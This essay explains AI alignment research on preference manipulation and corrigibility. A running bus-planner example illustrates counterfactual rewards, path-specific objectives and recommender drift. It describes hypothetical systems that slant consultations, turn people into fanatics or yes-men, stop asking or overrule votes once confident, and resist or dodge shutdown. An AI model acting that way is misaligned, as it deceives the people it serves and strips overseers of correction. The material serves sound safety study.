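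The other difficulty, raised by the scare campaign, is that the rule gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could produce, whether or not it ever does. A planner able to make residents terrified of change would have to keep the present network, because residents in that state would reject both alternatives. The better a system is at manipulating people, the less the rule may allow it to do. That could be a sensible precaution, but it also lets purely hypothetical preferences block a plan that everybody wants.

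### Fanatics and yes-men

So far, influence has meant giving people a particular new preference. Stuart Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes two ways an AI system could change people to suit itself. It could turn them into fanatics for a goal it finds easy to achieve, or into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests.

Looking for a way to detect such manipulation, Armstrong considers an AI that earns a goal's score only if people agree to pursue that goal. The AI gains by getting them to agree to whichever goal scores highest. A designer can change which goal that is by adding points to a goal's score or multiplying it. If the AI cannot influence people's values, the change makes no difference, because people still choose the goal and the best way to achieve it is the same. But if the AI can influence their values, it will try to make them fanatical about a different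 goal. People's final values should therefore not depend sensitively on how the designer scaled the goals.

In the bus example, frequent service scores 10 and wide coverage scores 4. Adding 10 points to wide coverage would not change an honest consultation. A planner that had been making residents fanatical about frequent service would switch to making them fanatical about wide coverage, and an auditor who compared the two versions would see the difference.

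The test can miss a planner that turns residents into yes-men. The planner gains from agreeable residents under either scoring, so it would produce the same attitudes in both versions. Only the verdicts would differ, because yes-men approve whichever plan the planner proposes. An auditor should therefore compare verdicts as well as attitudes, and be suspicious of a panel that no longer refuses anything.

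### When people ought to change their minds

A system may sometimes be right to change people's views. In the second example from Carroll and colleagues, which has the same payoffs as Bob's, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she does not want nudges. Once she is energised, she wants them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though some would call the nudge paternalistic. A rule that uses only the payoffs and the effects of each action has to treat the two cases alike. To treat them differently, a designer needs information that the model leaves out, such as how the change came about.

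Counting only people's first-year views would also defeat the purpose of consulting them again. Main-road riders on the panel may learn from other members that some estates have no other way to reach a hospital, and change their minds. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. On that view, a planner that kept residents from hearing a good argument would also be at fault.

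The opposing worry is that people who have changed are poor judges of whether they should have changed. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling content and endorsing what the assistant did, though her earlier self might have been horrified. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that knowing a system satisfies people's expressed preferences is not enough to tell whether it respects their agency or shapes what they come to want.

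Philosophers have discussed the same problem for nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person afterwards judges that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge could produce that judgement. A yes-man, for instance, would endorse anything done to him. Pettigrew's stronger test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to a series of actions.

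A drawback of requiring approval beforehand is that people cannot always foresee what will persuade them. A resident who is sure that frequent service is wrong might refuse to approve anything that could change her mind, including accurate information. But Pettigrew's version relies on judgements that already give some weight to what the person values at other times, so this resident could approve in advance if she cared about what she might come to value later. How much weight she should give those later values remains disputed. Edna Ullmann-Margalit questions whether a decision that changes the self can be rational at all, because the standards for judging it change too.

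### Telling a change of mind from noise

People's answers can change without learning or manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that moral preferences change over time, and differently from person to person. Some people seem to be working out what they think, and if so, their later answers are the better guide. Others vary more or less at random. The paper suggests reweighting the data when changes are legitimate and using noise-tolerant methods when they are random, but a designer has to know why the answers changed to choose between them.

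A yearly bus panel could average the answers of a resident who goes back and forth, and give more weight to the later answers of one whose view has gradually settled. Neither method protects against steering. If five years of slanted leaflets slowly moved residents towards frequent service, their answers would look much like those of residents whose views had settled on their own. Giving the later answers more weight would then reward the planner for steering residents slowly.

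*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". The proposal focuses on how people's preferences change, which their final answers alone don't show. But whoever regulates this influence still needs a standard for which kinds are acceptable.

One possible standard is to count a changed preference if the person agreed beforehand to the process that changed it. Before the consultation starts, the panel could agree on who will supply information, how opponents will reply and how often it will vote, and accept whatever views it reaches that way. A resident could agree to hear both sides without knowing which would persuade her. A change brought about in some other way, such as by private messages from the planner, would not count.

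This allows learning without counting every endorsement as valid, but it depends heavily on the first agreement. A panel whose views had already been distorted by a misleading campaign could choose a process that again locked in the distortion. Members also cannot foresee every method of persuasion a capable planner might discover, and if they can amend the agreement later, the planner gains by influencing the amendment. The council could therefore record the panel's views before and after each round. A plan that passes under both sets of views can go ahead. If it passes only under the later views, someone other than the planner should find out what changed them, and the planner's score should not depend on the answer. This would delay some good decisions, and the investigators would still have to judge which reasons for changing one's mind are good.

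## Scoring against the answer people would have given anyway

A council that cannot stop its bus planner from influencing residents can still make the influence worthless. To do so, it scores the planner against an answer that the planner has no means of changing. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope that contains a reward function, which an AI agent must maximise. They compare three instructions:

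- **Maximise the reward that someone wrote an hour ago.** The agent can find out what the reward is but cannot change it.
- **Maximise the reward that someone will write in an hour's time.** This is highly riggable, because the agent can write the reward itself.
- **Maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on.** The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

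The first and last instructions both give the agent an uninfluenceable goal. The last one also takes into account anything the writer would have learned during the hour without the agent.

### Turning any learning process into an uninfluenceable one

The same trick works for any learning process *ρ*. The designer picks a default policy *π*, which is a fixed way of behaving that the agent need not follow. For each environment *μ*, the probability of a reward function *R* is then

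*P*(*R* | *η*<sub>*π*</sub>, *μ*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *P*(*h* | *π*, *μ*) *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*).

The designer imagines the default policy running in that environment and lists the complete histories *h* it could produce. The original process assigns probabilities to reward functions after each history, and the formula averages these probabilities, weighting each history by how likely it is. The agent's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can learn about the environment, and therefore about its goal, by acting, but it cannot change the goal.

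The comparison agent in the grid experiment asked the mother by default, but the construction works equally well with a bad default. If the default policy asks a slanted question, the slanted verdict becomes the standard, and the process is still uninfluenceable.

### The bus planner's new score

Suppose the council specifies a default consultation, a fixed procedure that the planner did not choose, in which a panel drawn by lot reads an independent leaflet and then answers a neutral question. The counterfactual answer is the one this panel would have given. As before, frequent service scores 10 and wide coverage scores 4, but the planner now scores only if it delivers the plan named in the counterfactual answer.

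Assume that slanted wording converts some supporters of wide coverage and nobody else. If the planner asks neutrally and runs the plan the panel picks, its expected score is

0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 4 = 6.4.

If it slants the question, the panel picks frequent service with probability 0.55. In 15 of those 55 percentage points, a neutral panel would have picked wide coverage, so the planner runs the wrong plan and scores 0. Its expected score is

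0.40 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 = 5.8.

The table extends the calculation to the other two ways of consulting, assuming that they also move votes only towards frequent service.

| How the system consults | Probability of a misleading verdict | Original expected score | New expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, neutral panel | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Slanted wording | 0.15 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Panel of main-road riders | 0.40 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
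| Persuasion campaign | 0.50 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

Neutral asking now scores highest because it is the most informative. The planner would still score more if residents already favoured frequent service, but persuading them no longer adds points. The campaign scores less than 4, which is what the planner would get by running frequent service without asking anyone.

The new score penalises steering only when it makes the planner lose information. A planner could ask neutrally, record the answer, and then start persuading residents. If persuasion took no resources, the planner would have no reason to do it or to avoid it. But if persuaded residents also took the bus more often, persuasion would raise passenger numbers, and the planner would again have a reason to do it. Path-specific objectives generalise the counterfactual approach to deal with these remaining incentives to steer.

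### Freezing a model of people's tastes

Everitt and colleagues use a frozen preference model in much the same way. They redesigned a recommender to earn the clicks this model predicts. Designers train the model separately to predict which posts a user with their original tastes would click. The recommender still has an incentive to influence the predictions by choosing different posts, so it shows posts the user likes.

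This works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of earlier posts. Suppose a new user clicks 30 per cent of gardening posts and 20 per cent of angry political ones, but after a week of angry posts would click 50 per cent of those (invented figures). A model trained mainly on people who have already had that week will predict something near 50 per cent for angry posts. A recommender rewarded by this model will show angry posts from the first day, even though the user's later opinions don't affect its score. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. The prediction for angry posts would then be 20 per cent, so the recommender would show gardening posts instead.

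A council could train a similar model on polls that the town clerk ran before the planner existed. It would have to update the model carefully, because any poll taken after the planner's leaflets went out could bring the leaflets' influence back into the score.

### Who picks the default, and how anyone knows the answer

"If we had not turned you on" is a clear default when somebody was going to fill in the envelope anyway. But without the planner, the council might never have polled residents about buses. The council therefore has to describe a particular consultation to use as the default, including who takes part and what they read. If the planner can influence that description, it can change the answer it is scored against instead of influencing the vote.

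Estimating the answer is harder, because once the planner has asked a slanted question, nobody observes what the panel would have said to a neutral one. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano warns that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. A default that almost never happens has this problem, since there is little evidence of what people do under it.

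The council can get evidence by sometimes actually running the default consultation. For instance, it could pick one decision in ten at random, poll a separate panel, and seal the result before the planner contacts anyone. It could then score the planner only on those decisions and multiply the score by ten. This leaves every expected score in the table unchanged as long as the planner cannot tell which decisions the council has picked. The scores would be noisier, so training or evaluating the planner would take longer.

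It is easier to have a statistical model estimate the counterfactual answer every time, but the planner then gains by exploiting the model's mistakes, particularly if the model relies on records the planner keeps.

### When people have good reasons to change their minds

An hour-old envelope is unlikely to be out of date, but a standard based on the first year's vote would not reflect anything residents have learned since.

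Asking what the default panel would say today partly fixes this. The standard then reflects changes that would have happened without the planner, such as a new estate or higher fuel prices, but not anything residents learned only because of the planner. Suppose the planner discovers that a bridge on the main road cannot carry frequent buses, and all the residents who hear this switch to wide coverage. A default panel that never heard it would still choose frequent service, so the planner would score nothing for giving residents what they now want.

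The council could add the planner's verified findings to the default leaflet. The counterfactual answer would then be better informed, but the planner could influence it by choosing what to investigate, as in the example of the honest study, and this influence would grow the more the answer relied on the planner's findings.

### Why a confident system stops asking

The planner scores by delivering the right plan, and it may be able to guess that plan without a vote. Let *p* be its probability that the default panel would choose frequent service, and suppose it loses 0.25 points for holding a vote. If *p* is at least 2/7, its best guess is frequent service, which has an expected score of 10*p*. A neutral vote would raise this to 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), a gain of 4(1 − *p*) before the deduction.

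At *p* = 0.40 the vote is worth 2.4 points, and the planner asks. At *p* = 0.95 it is worth 0.2, and the planner runs frequent service without asking. If the planner were 95 per cent confident of wide coverage, a vote would be worth 0.5 points because it might show that the 10-point plan was right, and the planner would ask. The planner therefore needs less confidence to skip the vote when its guess is the plan that scores best for it.

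Once the planner can tell from its other observations what the panel would say, the vote adds no information and the planner will skip it. When the comparison agent in the grid already knew the mother's answer, it went straight for the money without asking her.

This may be what people want from a household assistant. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion as practically useless. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, and a corrigible system accepts correction, including being switched off.) One contributor to the post prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated, so that it is right about 95 per cent of the time when it is 95 per cent confident. But a planner with a badly wrong model of the town may skip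 the votes that would have exposed the error.

### Fully updated deference

Assistance games face a more general version of this objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. In such a game, the system defers to people because they know more about the goal than it does, and it loses that reason once it has learned all it can from them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off.

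The AI concludes that blue was wrong. If it guesses between the other two, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. The argument for deference is that if it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want, and the AI may expect this to do better than a guess. But it can do better still by staying on, finding out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and making those. If people want neither, this learning leads it to the wrong goal, and it has resisted being switched off, which was the only action that would have helped.

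The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post includes an exchange between MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell replies that the AI in the story is certain of a terrible goal only because its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. He says an AI that considered more possible goals would act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that if those goals leave out the true one but include one that delivers 99.9 per cent of its value, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

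Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops learning once it expects no further evidence worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also anticipate that point and protect itself in advance. He doubts that anyone knows how to write a starting set of possibilities that would lead to the right goal. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's goals that can't be corrected.

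For a consultation requirement, the objection holds in less extreme cases too. The bus planner stopped asking at 95 per cent confidence simply because it would lose a quarter of a point by holding a vote. Russell's reply is still relevant to how much harm follows. Suppose residents want minibuses that can be booked by phone, but the planner considers only the two original plans. It will read every complaint about one plan as support for the other. A planner that assigned even a small probability to residents wanting minibuses could learn from the complaints.

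A system may also overrule an answer after asking for it. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a person who mistakenly orders a shutdown 10 per cent of the time, and notes that a system aware of this may sometimes ignore the order. Suppose the bus planner scores only if it delivers the plan residents really prefer, and the panel names the other plan one time in ten. If the panel votes for wide coverage, running frequent service anyway has the higher expected score whenever

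10 × 0.1*p* > 4 × 0.9(1 − *p*),

which holds once *p* is above about 0.78. A planner that confident would run frequent service whatever the panel said, so even a free vote would be worthless to it. The counterfactual answer has an advantage here. If the planner runs exactly the default consultation, the panel's vote is correct by definition, and the planner has no grounds to overrule it.

### Faulty goals and a separate rule

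An assistance-game agent treats a shutdown order as evidence that shutting down is better, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate about whether this is desirable. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this makes shutdown depend on the parts of the system that may be broken. In his example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the system's reward function, which would make the system value the −50 outcome at 54.

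A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the human says. In 5 per cent of cases this loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human is better off without the system. A shutdown instruction that the system can ignore does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to follow it. If the programmers instead force the system to obey, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else. The average is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

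Even a forced shutdown fails if the system can avoid the situations in which it applies. A bus planner could similarly split a large timetable change into small ones that don't require a vote. Rewarding a system for shutting down also makes it shut down when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the system would lose by shutting down, the system is indifferent, so the slightest gain from avoiding the shutdown button is enough to make it do so.

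Carey also examines a safeguard based on a trial period. The system follows people's instructions for a fixed number of steps, and may act on its own afterwards only if it has predicted those instructions accurately. This fails if the system confuses two instructions. For example, a planner that records "frequent service if the estates keep a bus" as "frequent service" will count its predictions as correct every time, and will then stop asking.

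Carey recommends a small, simple module, ideally with formally verified code, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to disable the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game but does not supply a design.

One alternative is to keep the system uncertain, so that it always has something to ask. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites the finding that too much uncertainty about rewards makes a system perform worse, so designers have to strike a balance. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) removes deference from this trade-off by ranking five separate objectives in strict order of priority. Deference comes first and the task reward last, so no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. A bus planner built this way would hold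 the vote even when it was sure of the result.

However, forcing a confident planner to ask and obey can bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose the planner is 95 per cent sure that the default panel would choose frequent service. If the vote it held always matched the default panel's, neutral asking would score 9.7, the highest possible score. If it instead polls a smaller panel that matches only nine times in ten, neutral asking scores 0.9 × 9.7, or about 8.7. A question slanted enough to guarantee frequent service scores 9.5, so by the planner's own estimate, slanting the question protects residents from a sampling error.

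The council can remove that incentive by having the clerk run the full default consultation and making its result binding. The answer is then no longer counterfactual, but the town has to pay for a proper poll each time. That expense is reasonable for a new network but high for moving a bus stop, where a predicted answer and an occasional random check may have to suffice.

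## Path-specific objectives: no credit for changing people's views

Even when the bus planner is scored against the counterfactual answer, it can still gain by persuading residents after the vote, if they then ride more. Suppose advertising frequent service takes 1 point off its score and the extra passengers add 2 points (both figures are invented). The council could ban advertising, but it cannot list every way of changing people's minds.

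Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a more general remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). A path-specific objective credits an action only for effects that occur through causal paths the designer has chosen. The council would count the passengers the planner gains by improving the buses, but not those it gains by changing residents' views.

### What makes a state delicate

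The method divides the world into delicate and robust parts. A delicate part is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

They give five reasons why a state may be subtle. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values. Designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking correctly. The system may be able to alter the reward so that it no longer penalizes the alteration. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if a system earned points for moving a market price. Or the designers may want to leave the matter to somebody else, as judges do when they apply the law without regard to political consequences. The last reason fits a residents' panel well, because a council that could say which views residents ought to hold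 would have little need to consult them.

Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. A puzzle box is both manipulable and stable. It opens if someone presses the right spots, but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs may be fairly stable too, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. The safety of the method depends on this hypothesis.

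### Scoring with views held to their default course

For the bus planner, the method has four steps:

1. Declare residents' views delicate, and treat everything else, such as vehicles and timetables, as robust.
2. Choose a default action, for instance running the agreed service without advertising it.
3. Estimate how residents' views would develop if the planner took the default action.
4. Score each possible action as if views followed that course, while everything else responded to the action.

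Let *a* be the action, *ā* the default action, and *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub> the course that views would take under the default. Let *π* be the policy the planner expects to follow afterwards, and *U* its total score. The path-specific score of *a* is then

*U*<sub>*π*, *Z*<sub>*ā*</sub>, *a*</sub>.

This is the score the planner would get by taking *a* now and following *π* later, if views developed as though it had taken *ā*. An ordinary score would use *Z*<sub>*a*</sub>, the views that result from *a*. The full definition also subtracts the score under the default action, which is the same for every *a* and so doesn't change which action is best.

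The council would therefore calculate passenger numbers using the views of residents who never saw the advertisements. The planner would not gain the 2 extra points, and would still lose the 1 point it spent. Punctual buses would still raise its score, because residents with unchanged views would use them more.

On a causal diagram, the calculation removes the arrows into later views from the planner's action and from the parts of the world that the action affects. No path then leads from the action through views to the score, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on views. The arrows out of views remain, so the planner has a reason to find out what residents think and serve them accordingly. The arrows are removed only in the calculation, so advertisements in the town still change minds and the panel's verdict is still binding.

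### Choosing a baseline

The designer has to predict views in a situation that may never occur. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to do it.

| Baseline | How the designer predicts views | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulate how they would develop under a trusted default policy | A good simulator of the system and the people exists |
| State | Apply a rule for how views usually develop | The usual trend is known, but a full simulation is impossible |
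| Fixed state | Keep views as they are at the start | The designer can record them and expects little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two to be rules of thumb. A bus council could simulate its default consultation, extend the trend in polls from before the planner existed, or simply reuse the latest poll. Reusing the poll would be a poor choice if a large new estate were about to open.

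Whichever baseline the council picks, the prediction must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it is used to score. If the clerk updated the trend with a poll taken after the advertisements appeared, the planner would again gain by advertising.

The framework covers several earlier proposals. The counterfactual answer is like a policy baseline with the reward function as the delicate state, and the frozen preference model is a fixed-state baseline. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives a system feedback on a different action from the one it took, so the action it took cannot corrupt the feedback. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a policy baseline whose default policy is the system's own, sampled again. They point out that all these proposals also need the delicate state to be stable, which earlier work had not acknowledged.

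### A person on the path

Their simplest test is a small invented world in which an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the path-specific score fixes it at "on the path".

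| Agent | What it does | Score | Score with 11 points off for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10 per cent chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gains nothing by barging, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way. A designer could have penalised barging in this world, but the path-specific agent behaves well without that penalty. This matters when an agent could change people's views, because nobody knows what the penalty for that should be.

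The agent in the last row sometimes barges by accident, about once in 20 runs, as the difference between its two scores implies. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to the world as it is without having planned to change it. This is less reassuring in a consultation, because a planner that had accidentally misled its panel would carry on with whatever plan the panel chose and would have no incentive to correct the mistake.

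### Less drift in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's simulation of content recommendation. Neural networks recommend 10 types of article to 10 types of user. Users who click become more likely to return, and users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst. An ordinary recommender does well by attracting predictable users and making their tastes more predictable.

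The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They then had the simulation choose which recommenders to copy using scores calculated with preferences held to a baseline. The policy baseline used the preferences users would have if recommendations were random, the state baseline had each user's liking for their favourite topic grow slightly at every step, and the fixed-state baseline used their starting preferences.

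After 2,000 steps, all three versions had produced less preference drift than the ordinary recommender, averaged over 100 random seeds, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and the extra calculations added less than 15 per cent to training time. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves recommenders to a different group of users at every step, slowed drift at first but led to more of it later, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

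Preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random, since the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster by showing people the same topics more often. The path-specific score removed the incentive to change users' preferences, but serving users well still changed them. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much drift would have been best for users, because they did not know what good preferences would look like in this setting. The simulated users also followed a simple rule, so the experiment shows that the method can work when the causal structure is known but provides little evidence about how much real people would drift.

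### The bus planner becomes indifferent

Suppose the council treats the panel's verdict as delicate and fixes the probability of a verdict for frequent service at its default of 0.40. However the planner consults the panel, its expected score is then 6.4, the same as for neutral asking, minus anything it spends. The table compares this with its original score and its score against the counterfactual answer.

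| How the system consults | Original score | Counterfactual answer | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, neutral panel | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Slanted wording | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Panel of main-road riders | 8.8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Persuasion campaign | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.4 |

The campaign now lowers the planner's score by a point and earns no credit in return, so the planner will not run it. But the planner has no reason to prefer a neutral panel to a hand-picked one. It did under the counterfactual answer, because a neutral vote was the most informative. Under the path-specific score, an uninformative vote is just as good as an informative one.

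A small difference in expense can then decide which panel the planner chooses. If main-road riders are 0.1 points cheaper to reach, perhaps because they gather at a few busy stops, the hand-picked panel scores 6.5 and the planner chooses it. The real panel will then pick frequent service with probability 0.80, the same probability as when the planner was trying to win the vote. Removing an incentive to steer therefore does not make a consultation neutral, even though an auditor who looked only for an incentive to influence the verdict would find none.

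The path-specific score does let the council enforce neutrality with a smaller penalty. Suppose the council deducts points whenever the planner departs from the default procedure. Under the original score, the deduction would have to exceed 2.5 points, which includes the 0.1 saved by using the hand-picked panel, to stop the planner from choosing that panel. Under the path-specific score, it would only have to exceed 0.1. The council can apply this deduction without judging anyone's views, because it can check the list of respondents and the wording directly. A departure it cannot see, such as a convenient choice of venue, could still affect the vote.

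### Effects that no experiment can show

The verdict calculation was easy because the example supplied the default probability. With real residents, the council would have to estimate what would happen if an action had its usual effect on everything except the residents' views. Farquhar and colleagues warn that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step.

Suppose the planner tries a new route in March, and the council scores it by the number of passengers in June. People who ride in March get into the habit of taking the bus, and the council wants to count that effect. They also talk to their neighbours about the route and change their neighbours' views, and the council wants to leave that effect out. To score the trial, the council needs to know how many people would ride in June if March's passengers had formed their habits but had never talked to anyone. The number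 of March passengers would have to take two values at once, its real value for habits and its default value for views. The council could measure the trial's total effect by running it in half the town, but no district would have that combination of values.

A simulator can produce it, because the designer can set each variable separately. Without a simulator, the designer has to make assumptions about how the variables are related. Carey cites a 2022 study by Carroll and others showing that, under one plausible set of assumptions, a designer can infer what users would have clicked if the system had not changed their preferences. The method estimates people's hidden preferences from gradual changes in their behaviour over long periods. A bus council that polls once a year would have far less data for such estimates.

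An inaccurate simulator does not restore the planner's incentive to change people's views, provided its predictions don't depend on the planner's action. But it can lead the planner to make poor decisions about everything else. The council must also decide where to draw the boundaries between variables and find a way to observe people's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues list both as practical difficulties, and add that choosing what counts as delicate is an ethical decision.

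### Side effects that look like steering

Proving that a state is stable is much harder than showing that it is unstable, which can be done by finding ordinary behaviour that harms it. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, or for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

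Some evidence suggests that survey answers are less stable than that. In the study by Austin and colleagues, talking to an AI interviewer shifted people's answers on immigration even though it had instructions not to ask leading questions. No path-specific objective would have prevented that shift, because the interviewer was not trying to cause it. A bus council could test for this by running several harmless-looking versions of its consultation and seeing how much the verdict changes.

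Side effects are particularly troublesome when they correlate with the score. Carey gives the example of persuasive videos that users prefer to click on even before the videos change their minds. A recommender scored on those users' original tastes would still choose the persuasive ones. A planner could likewise choose a leaflet that residents enjoy reading and that also happens to favour frequent service.

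*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes how the calculation itself can fail. In its example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent to sell weapons. A longsword and a more expensive mace are equally good. If the opponent carries the mace, the new player comes to overrate it but also learns how to fight with one. The designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed, though the player's knowledge of how to fight still counts.

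Every player in the system's data who learned to use the mace also came to overrate it, so two explanations for why players buy it fit the data equally well. If the system has learned that players buy the mace because they rank it higher, holding the ranking fixed removes the gain. If it has learned instead that they buy the mace because they know how to use it, that knowledge stands in for the ranking the designer tried to exclude. The system will then predict the same purchases as before and keep choosing opponents who carry maces.

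A system with more data might find some players who learned about the mace and did not overrate it. Armstrong and Gorman warn that these could be very unusual people, such as an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then plan for everyone based on the artist's behaviour.

The bus planner's advertisements could cause the same confusion, because they make residents favour frequent service and also teach them the main-road timetable. If the council holds views fixed but lets timetable knowledge count, a statistical model could attribute all the new passengers to the timetable. The planner would then receive the full 2 points for advertising, although the diagram shows no path through views. To prevent this, the council could send some residents only a timetable and compare how often they and other residents ride.

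A commenter on the same post gives a case in which the method works. A site designed to maximize clicks shows a user up to five more posts, one after another, stopping if the user doesn't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. The first panda post has only a 0.4 probability of a click, but a user who clicks on it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts get about 0.97. If the calculation holds the user's tastes fixed, the panda posts get only about 0.66, so the site shows cats. The commenter adds that if every available post changes people's opinions, those opinions will change whatever the system chooses, and prefers to say that the method suppresses an incentive instead of removing it.

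### Why not penalise the change itself?

If side effects are the problem, the council could deduct points for any change in residents' views. Such a deduction, called an impact measure, grows with the distance between the state that results from an action and a baseline state. Carey points out that this gives the system an instrumental control incentive on what the designer wanted to protect, because the system now gains by keeping it close to the baseline.

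He thinks an impact measure is better when the designer knows how the state should behave and wants the system to defend it. For instance, a platform might want its recommender to protect users from political extremism that other people's posts encourage. A path-specific objective suits cases where change is welcome as long as the system does not cause it deliberately, such as when users discover new interests. An impact measure can also be easier to estimate, because experiments can compare the overall spread of views under two policies without working out what each person would have thought.

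An impact measure that deducts for changed views has a serious drawback in a consultation. In the earlier example, residents switch to wide coverage once the planner tells them about the weak bridge. Under this measure, the planner would gain by talking them back out of wide coverage or by never mentioning the bridge. A planner with a path-specific objective gains nothing by doing either.

### Whether the planner still cares about correction

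The path-specific planner also gains nothing from mentioning the bridge. This raises the broader question of whether a system with no stake in the verdict still has any use for correction. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examines this question for a system that people may need to shut down. One of the designs it discusses, causal indifference, scores the system as if something outside its control had set the instruction. The paper describes this design as a kind of path-specific objective. The system has no incentive to influence the instruction, but it does have an incentive to prepare for every instruction it might receive and to avoid creating other systems that would ignore a shutdown.

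The bus planner would prepare in the same way. Suppose wide coverage needs a fleet of small buses. Ordering them in advance lowers the score by 0.5 points, and without them wide coverage would score 2 instead of 4. With the verdict held at its default, wide coverage has probability 0.60, so the small buses are worth 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 points and the planner orders them. Under the original score, the planner picks its own panel and wide coverage has probability 0.20. The buses are then worth only 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 they use up, so the planner doesn't order them. If its panel of main-road riders voted for wide coverage anyway, the town would get the version that scores 2. Cutting the path through the verdict therefore makes the planner better prepared to carry out a decision it would not have chosen.

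But it does not make the planner help the panel decide well. Carey and Everitt note that causal indifference gives a system no incentive to inform people properly. They prove that a system does people no harm on average if three conditions hold:

- The system is obedient, so it shuts down when people ask.
- The people are vigilant, so they ask whenever letting it continue is expected to be worse than stopping it.
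- The system is cautious, so stopping it would not leave people worse off on average than a neutral outcome.

If continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilant people ask the system to stop, an obedient system does so, and caution ensures that stopping is acceptable. Vigilance depends on what people know, and a planner that is indifferent to their verdict has no reason to inform them. Even together, vigilance, obedience and caution leave some room for manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, a system cures cancer and also manipulates its user into giving it more computing power, and the user is still better off letting it continue.

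### Moving the cut

A path-specific objective can leave out any set of arrows. The council could therefore try to keep the incentive to inform by holding only the selection of respondents and the wording at their defaults, while counting the effects of information.

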